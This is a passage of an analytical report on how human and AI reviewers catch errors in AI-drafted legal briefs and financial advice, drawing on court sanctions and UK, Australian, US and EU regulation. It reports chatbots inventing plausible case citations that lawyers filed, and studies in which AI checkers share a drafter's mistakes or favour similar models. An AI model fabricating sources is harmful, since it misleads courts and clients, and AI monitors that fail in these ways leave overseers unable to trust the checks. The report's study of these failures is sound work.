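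Robinson admonished the fifth and most junior lawyer, Michael Doell, but did not fine him, because his supervisors had neither expected nor told him to check the substance of Seth's work, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026). She also ordered one of the supervisors to file a description of his firm's procedures for keeping future filings accurate. Seth wrote that he would no longer use AI to find cases and had told his paralegal not to either.

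The other case involves Sullivan & Cromwell, a large firm that already had a second review in place. On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Opposing lawyers noticed the false citations, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Nine days after filing, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) confirmed in a letter to the judge that some of the errors were AI hallucinations.

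The firm had policies on using AI and separate policies on reviewing citations. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the AI policies, and the citation review, which PYMNTS describes as an internal secondary process, did not catch the resulting errors. A reviewer who looked up every citation should have noticed that some were false. The review may have covered only a sample of the citations or only their format, or the reviewer may have skipped steps because the motion was an emergency.

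Sullivan & Cromwell submitted a corrected motion and reread all its filings in the matter. It found no other errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reported that the firm was still considering whether to strengthen its training and review.

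### Relying on a colleague

In the three cases with sanctions, the judges and the special master did not fully excuse lawyers for trusting a colleague. Manasco cited earlier cases that took the same view. In one, Wadsworth v. Walmart, a lawyer used AI to write motions that cited nine cases, eight of them invented. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* reported that two colleagues had signed the motions without reading them. The judge fined them too, because a lawyer who signs a motion cannot delegate the duty to check it.

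Trust in a colleague sometimes reduced the penalty. Robinson treated Doell more leniently because of what his supervisors had expected of him. Manasco gave Cranford and Lunsford the same sanctions as Reeves, although neither knew that he had used AI. She released Chism, whose name was also on a motion, because he had no supervisory role and there was no sign that he had let anyone use his signature. The lawyers' responsibility thus depended on their authority and on whether they had let their names be used on the filing, as well as on whether they had read it.

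Five lawyers signed the Lexos brief, and each had a legal duty to make a reasonable inquiry, but that did not ensure that anyone checked the citations. A firm could assign the check to one named person, who would open every cited decision and copy out the sentence that supports the argument. An invented decision would be hard to miss this way, because there would be no real text to copy.

Automation bias may explain why Copeland, Reeves and Seth trusted the AI, but not why the lawyers who received their text failed to check it. Those lawyers didn't know that AI had helped to produce the text, and relied on a respected colleague. If Copeland had labelled his outline as AI-assisted, Vahedy might have looked up its citations along with his own.

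The invented citations were also plausible. Butler Snow pointed out that real cases supported the same legal arguments, and Wilner noted that the false citations in Lacey's brief were not far from the actual law. Neither Wilner nor Manasco accepted plausibility as a defence, but it helps explain the failures, because an experienced lawyer who checked only whether the argument made sense would have found little to object to.

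Opponents found the errors first in three of the four main cases. The exception was Lacey, in which both sides filed their briefs at the same time and Wilner checked the citations before State Farm could respond. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes and no reason to trust the author. Someone who receives unsuitable pension advice usually has no such opponent checking it.

Courts can also miss wrong citations. On his first reading, Wilner caught only two of the roughly nine in the brief because he had not looked up every case. He wrote that the brief had persuaded or at least interested him, and that he had almost included the false material in an order of his own.

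### Drafts that never reach a court

The known cases include only invented citations that the lawyers missed and someone else later noticed. Judges don't hear about citations that a second reviewer removed before filing, and those that the opponent and the court also miss don't lead to sanctions. The known cases therefore show how review can fail, but not how often it does. As in the FCA's file reviews, the same number of errors can get past good reviewers who receive many faulty drafts and poor reviewers who receive few.

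*Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reported that a database of such incidents had grown from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. The increase may be because lawyers are using AI more, opponents are checking more carefully, or reviewers are missing more. Many entries also concern small firms and people representing themselves, who may have had no second reviewer.

Butler Snow's later investigation gives a rare indication of how many filings were free of such errors. The firm paid outside lawyers to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases involving the five lawyers, and they found no other invented citations. That puts the known error rate at about two filings in 330, or 0.6%. This low rate doesn't show that the lawyers' review catches errors, because the five also swore that they had never used ChatGPT or a similar public chatbot for citations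 in any other filing. If so, invented citations may have gone through their review only twice and been missed both times, a catch rate of zero.

As with the tax returns, measuring the catch rate would require the drafts from before the review. A law firm could save these drafts and look up every citation in both the draft and the filed version. Looking up the citations would take little expert judgement.

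## AI that drafts or checks financial advice: rules and practice

In several of the court cases, lawyers trusted text without knowing that a colleague had taken it from a chatbot. Financial advisers now use similar software to take notes of client meetings, fill in the client's details and draft the suitability report, which gives the recommendation and the reasons for it. Software can also check the finished file. A second reviewer may therefore read a recommendation that AI drafted from AI-written notes, along with the result of an AI check.

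Regulators in Britain, Australia and the United States mostly apply their existing rules to AI that drafts or checks financial advice. They hold the firm responsible for what its software produces and expect people to oversee it, but they don't say what share of errors a human reviewer should catch.

### What advice firms use AI for

The FCA's *Understanding financial advice market* reports the plans of more than 4,100 British advice firms, which the regulator surveyed in 2025.

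| Firm size | Will use AI in advice | Considering it | Will use AI in compliance | Considering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (1 to 5 advisers) | 14% | 33% | 10% | 35% |
| Medium | 38% | 43% | 27% | 54% |
| Large (more than 50 advisers) | 52% | 43% | 37% | 59% |

The table counts firms, and the large ones make up 1% of the total but advise on half of all client assets. AI may therefore soon affect a larger share of advice than the small-firm figures suggest. Among firms of every size, fewer had definite plans to use AI in compliance than in advice, so some will use software to write reports before they use any to check them.

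More recent figures suggest that firms have acted on these plans. In Fidelity Adviser Solutions' *AI adoption accelerates across advice firms* (2026), 40% of advisers said their firm was using or implementing AI for suitability assessment and reporting, up from 11% a year earlier. For meeting notes, the share rose from 25% to 48%. Larger firms were again ahead, with 62% of advisers at firms with six or more client-facing advisers reporting AI in suitability work, compared with 24% at smaller firms. Fidelity runs a platform for advisers, and its figures include firms that are still installing the software.

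MoneyAge's *AI use by advice professionals doubles in past year* reports that the share of advice professionals using AI rose from 29% to 60% in a year, according to the Lang Cat, a consultancy. The professionals found it useful for administration, notes, handling data and drafting reports. But Financial Reporter's *AI use doubles among advisers but reluctance around client-facing adoption remains* reports that the consultancy's insight director said firms were reluctant to use AI for anything that would reduce the role of human judgement, and had no shared norms about acceptable use.

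Other surveys give very different figures. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA wealth management survey report* (2026) reports that 13% of wealth managers were using AI tools in an FCA survey of about 400 firms. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that 86% of financial firms were using AI in a joint survey by the FCA and the Bank of England. The surveys covered different firms and probably asked different questions. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud and an adviser who uses it to draft pension recommendations may both count as users. None of these figures shows how many recommendations AI drafted, how much a person changed them, or how many were wrong.

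### When AI writes the notes

An AI note-taker could give second reviewers a record of what the client said, which they have usually lacked. Many of the pension transfer files that the FCA reviewed were missing facts about the client's spending or goals, subjects that clients talk about in meetings. If the firm keeps the recording or a full transcript, a reviewer can check the adviser's account against it.

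Most reviewers will probably read only the AI summary of a client meeting. Suppose a client mentions that she owes her brother £40,000, and the summary leaves this out. The software uses the summary to fill in her financial details, then drafts a report from them. A reviewer who compares the two will find that they match. The debt is on the recording, but nobody has a reason to play it. The adviser was in the meeting and might remember the debt, so an adviser who reads the summary soon afterwards can catch an omission that a colleague would have no way to notice from the documents.

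A summary can also make a client sound more certain than they were. "I suppose I could live with a bad year" might become "comfortable with short-term losses". In a pension transfer, this could make a doubtful case look well documented, because the FCA expects the firm to rely on evidence gathered at the time, and an AI note is correctly dated even if it misstates what the client said.

The FCA already has guidance on software that assesses how a client feels about giving up guaranteed benefits. The firm should check whether the software can take account of seven factors, including the client's attitude to certainty of income and the chance that they will spend the money in an unplanned way. If the software leaves any out, the firm has to consider them separately. A firm could run a similar check on an AI system that drafts the whole report, by identifying which of the facts that decide suitability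 the system received and which it never requested.

### One specialist and an AI draft

In Britain, a pension transfer specialist must give or check transfer advice. The FCA's glossary defines a specialist as "an individual", so software can't fill that role. But the rule doesn't specify who or what may write the draft.

| Who drafts the advice | What the specialist does | Human judgements on the transfer |
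|---|---|---|
| An adviser who is not a specialist | Checks it | Two |
| The specialist | Gives it | One, formed from the client's facts |
| AI | Reviews it and gives it as their own | One, formed after reading the AI's answer |
| AI, for an adviser who is not a specialist | Checks it | Two if the adviser has judged the draft, otherwise one |

Suppose a firm has a specialist check the work of an adviser who isn't a specialist. If the firm then has AI prepare the drafts and asks the specialist to deal with clients alone, one person makes a decision that used to involve two. The firm still complies, because a specialist gives the advice and the rule does not require a second specialist.

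A specialist working alone provides the only human judgement, with or without AI. Without AI, the specialist has to work out the recommendation from the client's circumstances, whereas an AI draft supplies a finished recommendation and a plausible argument for it. The rules treat the specialist as the author of the advice even when they are reviewing an AI draft, and in that case no person has worked out the recommendation from the client's circumstances.

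Assigning two people to a case doesn't guarantee that both will properly assess the advice. The adviser may pass on the AI's draft after a quick read because a specialist will check it, and the specialist may assume that the adviser, who has met the client, has already checked the draft against the client's needs.

Whether clients are worse off with AI drafts depends on how often the drafts are wrong. If advisers get 20% of recommendations wrong and specialists catch 60% of those, 8% remain wrong after review. If specialists reviewing AI drafts catch only 34% of the errors, as the physicians in the CORA study did, the AI could get no more than about 12% of its drafts wrong to match that 8%. A good system might manage this, but the firm would need to measure both the AI's error rate and the specialists' catch rate to know.

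The specialist could recover some independence by judging the case before opening the draft, as one group did in Yan's experiment.

### What regulators expect of the human reviewer

The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice. It draws on the FCA's supervision of firms and on tests that firms ran with its help. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the FCA's publication includes 20 short case studies and covers tools that staff use to support their decisions, including tools from outside suppliers.

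The FCA proposed no new rules. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), it wants human oversight to be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise. Some firms had deployed AI before setting up clear governance, so their staff had no clear way to challenge a decision or report a problem.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the FCA's board, describes how the human role could shrink. Its arrangements range from people using AI as a tool to AI acting continuously while people watch the results. In between, AI may recommend an option and leave the decision to a person, or prepare an action for a person to authorise. A specialist who signs finished AI reports is authorising them in this sense. If the firm moves on to watching results, nobody reads each recommendation before the client receives it.

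According to *The Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm CMS, firms will have to do more than say that a human is "in the loop". They will need to be clear about what the oversight involves, what information reviewers receive and how the firm records their challenges. An advice firm that kept such records could see how often and why reviewers changed AI drafts, but not how many errors they missed.

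People remain responsible for financial advice even when AI does the work. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, named individuals answer for parts of a firm's business and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that the regime is generally considered robust where AI supports a human decision, but that Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace as systems act more independently. In December 2025, the FCA reported a strong consensus that AI should improve mortgage advice without replacing advisers, and said complex cases still needed human judgement, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025).

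ASIC's *Beware the gap* (Report 798, 2024) examined 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and advice firms as of December 2023. Most firms said that most of their models had a human in the loop. This could mean that a person made each decision with the model's help, looked only at exceptions, helped to train the model, or tested it periodically. Someone who only tests the model periodically can't stop a wrong recommendation to a particular client.

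One firm used a model from an outside platform to score how likely loan applicants were to default. About ten months after launch, an internal report called the model a "black box" and said nobody could explain how its variables affected an applicant's score. The firm kept using it for several months. A loan officer could have overruled a score, but would have had little basis for deciding which ones to overrule.

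ASIC told firms to consider whether they had staff who could understand their AI and review its output. It chose firms that were likely to be using AI and did not test what happened to their customers, so the report describes oversight arrangements but doesn't measure how well they work. The data are also old. When ASIC collected them, generative AI, the kind that drafts text, made up only 5% of the uses in operation but 22% of those in development.

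ASIC has since become more insistent. Its outlook for 2026 warned that AI may influence significant financial decisions without adequate oversight, according to Hall & Wilcox's *How regulation is catching up with AI for AFS licensees*. *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Mallesons, points out that if AI replaces or supplements human oversight, a firm may face questions about whether its staff and risk controls are still adequate.

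In September 2026 ASIC told banks that it would review how they use AI with customers, according to Reuters' *Australian regulator to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*. ASIC then made harm from poorly implemented AI an enforcement priority for 2027. Kennedys' *ASIC's 2027 Enforcement Priorities* (2026) reports that ASIC's chair, Sarah Court, stressed access to human review for customers who complain, make an insurance claim, deal with a scam or ask for financial help. Her list doesn't include a human check of advice before customers receive it.

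In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that its existing rules, including the duty to supervise, apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Its annual oversight report for 2026 lists human review of AI output, with regular checks for errors and bias, among the practices firms can consider.

A registered principal must still approve each sale of a deferred variable annuity. FINRA's 2007 guidance on the then-new rule allowed firms to use automated systems in this review, but a principal had to approve the system's criteria, keep the system up to date, examine the cases it flagged and remain responsible for every transaction. Software that compared each application with the customer's old contract could have found many of the misstatements at MetLife Securities. With only the application to check, it would have had the same problem as the principals.

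### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The human oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act apply only to uses that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.

Awareness is a modest goal, since wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after they were trained in AI. A provider could meet this duty by supplying clear warnings and training material, even if no one measured how many wrong outputs the overseers catch.

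Article 14 also contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. Even when the rule applies, both people start from the match the system has proposed, so although they may check it independently of each other, neither check is independent of the system.

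The EU AI Act's two-person rule does not cover financial advice, which is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, but the two-person rule does not cover those uses either. A bank's lending model may therefore need human oversight under Article 14 even though the same bank's pension advice software does not.

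The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force that July and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including biometric identification and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Forty hours, 80 files

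AI may also weaken the second review by giving the reviewer more to read. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week can spend two hours on each of 20 files. If AI helps the advisers produce 80 files a week, the reviewer has 30 minutes for each.

A reviewer with two hours might read the report, recalculate the charges and compare the client's old contract with the new one, but one with 30 minutes may have time only to read the report. The report is the part AI writes most fluently, and reading it alone won't reveal a surrender charge that the draft left out.

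The table shows how this could affect the catch rate if 10% of files are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of errors in two hours but only 25% in 30 minutes. These percentages are invented for illustration.

| How the reviewer spends 40 hours | Files issued | Wrong before review | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours on each of 20 files | 20 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 30 minutes on each of 80 files | 80 | 8 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
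| Two hours on 20 of 80 files, chosen at random | 80 | 8 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Two hours on 20 of 80 files, chosen by software that picks out 6 of the 8 wrong ones | 80 | 8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

With 30 minutes per file, the remaining error rate rises from 4% to 7.5%. AI drafts could make up for this if they contained fewer errors than the advisers' own. To bring the rate back to 4%, the AI would have to get only about 5.3% of drafts wrong instead of 10%. To keep the number of clients with bad advice at 0.8 a week, it would have to get only 1.3% wrong, because four times as many clients receive advice.

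Reviewing the files that the software flags catches more errors than skimming every file, but only if the software flags most of the files that contain errors. A reviewer who never opens the other 60 files won't find out if the software has missed errors in them.

The simplest remedy is to spend some of the saved time on review. Reviewing 80 files for two hours each takes 160 hours, or four reviewers. If AI saves advisers three hours per file, it saves 240 hours in all. The extra review takes 120 of those hours, so the firm still saves time, but only half as much as it would calculate from drafting alone.

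### The case for AI as the second reviewer

Few firms have people read every file. Firms in the FCA's 2025 survey reported reviewing around 30% of files on initial and replacement advice and around 20% on ongoing advice. Among small firms, 8% reviewed no initial advice and 19% reviewed no ongoing advice. The typical adviser has 150 clients, about 132 of whom receive ongoing advice, so if the firm reviews 20% of those clients' files, about 106 go unreviewed.

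Software can read every file. Suppose a human reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the files they open but opens only 30% of files, so they catch 24% of all errors. An AI checker that reads every file and catches half the errors in each would catch 50%, about twice as many. In a firm that samples its files, an AI checker can therefore find more of the bad advice than a person does, even if it is much worse at judging advice.

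An AI checker would probably be most useful for problems visible in the file itself, such as a missing figure for spending in retirement, contradictory statements about risk, or a charge that differs from the one in the product documents. At Mansion Park, 15 of the 18 sampled files that Andrew Allen had passed were missing necessary information.

AI can also compare files with one another, which might have exposed the pattern in Patrick Carroll's annuity exchanges sooner. ASIC found that in 2023 some Australian firms were already using AI in a similar way, to analyse transcripts of customers' calls for quality reviews, and others were starting to use it to pick out unusual cases for internal audit.

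Clients have also begun to use AI as a second reviewer. In a Wealthtime survey of 175 advisers, 63% said clients were using AI tools in connection with their advice. Checking or validating advice already given was the second most common use, at 50%, according to Professional Paraplanner's *Over a quarter of clients use AI tools to support advice*. A client can tell the AI about a debt that the adviser never recorded, which the firm's own AI checker couldn't find in the file. But the client may also describe the product wrongly, or drop sound advice because of a chatbot's response. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on advice from such a tool, according to The Paypers.

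### The case against

An AI checker that reads every file will wrongly flag many sound ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 files are wrong, and the checker flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 40 wrong files and 95 sound ones, so about seven in ten flags are false. A person who spends 30 minutes on each flagged file needs about 68 hours in total, and may well start dismissing flags without much thought.

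Reviewers may also stop looking closely at the files the checker has passed. Suppose a human reviewer alone catches 60% of errors. The firm adds an AI checker that catches half of all errors, and the firm corrects all of those. If the reviewer still caught 60% of the errors the checker missed, the two would catch 80% between them. If the reviewer became less careful and caught only 20% of those errors, the total would be 60%, the same as without the checker. Below 20%, the firm would catch fewer errors than it did without AI. In Cymek's experiments, second checkers did less after seeing a partner's nearly perfect verdicts, which suggests that reviewers are likely to relax somewhat, though not that the effect would be this large.

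Some facts are never recorded in the client's file, and some judgements depend on how the client said something. The FCA has warned firms against relying too heavily on language models to identify vulnerable clients without proper testing and safeguards, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). If a recently widowed client agrees to everything in a meeting, the transcript shows agreement, but an adviser in the room might have noticed distress.

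The rules also prevent a firm from using an AI checker in place of the specialist who confirms a pension transfer or the principal who approves an annuity. The AI can work alongside them, or check files that no rule requires a person to check.

The case for AI is strongest when it checks files that nobody would otherwise have read. If AI replaces a person who reads every file before the advice is issued, the firm has to show that the AI catches more errors than that person did, including errors of judgement. If the firm adds AI and keeps the person, the result depends mostly on whether that person still reads the files.

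### When the checker shares the drafter's mistakes

A firm might use the same language model to write advice and to check it. If the model misstates how a guarantee works when it drafts the report, it may make the same mistake when it checks the report. Using a different model should help, but perhaps less than the firm expects.

Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they picked independently and at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

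When a firm uses one model to check another, the damage comes from identical mistakes, because different answers at least show that something is wrong. Suppose a drafting model gets 100 recommendations wrong, and a second model, answering the same cases without seeing the drafts, gets 40 of them wrong too. If both models give the same wrong answer in 60% of those 40 cases, 24 errors pass unnoticed, and comparing the answers reveals the other 76. If they gave the same wrong answer in only a third of the 40, about 13 errors would pass, so the higher rate of agreement nearly doubles the number that get through.

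*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models grading other models' work gave higher marks to those that resembled them, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, and neither used advice files. Suitability isn't a multiple-choice question, so the 60% shouldn't go into a firm's calculations. Still, the studies give a firm good reason not to multiply two models' miss rates.

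Two products with different names may make the same mistakes because they run on the same underlying model. At four of the 23 firms ASIC examined, outside suppliers had developed every model in use, and one firm that bought most of its models could not identify the technique behind all of them. The FCA expects firms to understand their dependence on suppliers, including reliance on a single model. Mills raises the risk that many firms across the market could go wrong in the same way at once because they use similar models.

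The firm's instructions can also cause a drafter and a checker to make the same error. If a firm that favoured transfers, as Lighthouse did, told both its drafting and checking models that a wish for flexibility justifies a transfer, the checker would approve the drafter's unsuitable advice even if the two models shared no other weakness. An AI summary that omits a debt would also mislead both.

A firm can make the drafting and checking steps differ in more than the choice of model. The checker could receive the meeting transcript instead of the summary, and the client's facts without the recommendation. Ordinary software could recalculate fees and surrender charges from the contract, since a fixed formula will not go wrong in the same way as a language model. The checker's instructions could come from the regulator's suitability rules rather than the firm's report template.

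### Vendors' accuracy claims

A vendor's accuracy figure is unverified until someone independent has tested the product on files like the firm's own. When few files are wrong, even a true accuracy figure is a poor guide to the catch rate. A buyer needs to know the catch rate for each kind of error, the rate of false objections, and who decided which files were wrong.

Vendors may not provide detailed information about their AI models. One Australian firm told ASIC that "vendors are hesitant to provide details beyond standard marketing literature" because of intellectual property concerns. Another firm managed its suppliers better by requiring proof of independent validation, testing each model itself before using it, and arranging for suppliers to notify it of changes.

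Neither the FCA's survey nor ASIC's Report 798 tested whether AI can find errors in advice files. The Default Assistant trial comes closest, but it used court papers and did not measure how well the software worked alone.

A proper test would need a large set of files that experts had already judged, preferably after interviewing the clients. To estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, the tester needs roughly 250 files with wrong advice. At an error rate of 10%, that means judging about 2,500 files. Past reviews, such as the one at Lighthouse, could supply some of these with less work. But people wrote most or all of that advice, and a checker good at finding advisers' mistakes may miss those of a drafting model. The test should therefore include errors made by the firm's drafting software, as well as files with sound advice to show how often the checker objects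 wrongly.

The measured catch rate would apply only to the version tested. ASIC described a lender whose outside supplier recalibrated the model that scored borrowers. The lender noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and kept no record of what the change did. If a supplier updates a checker, the advice firm using it would have to run its test files through the new version before assuming that the old catch rate still holds.
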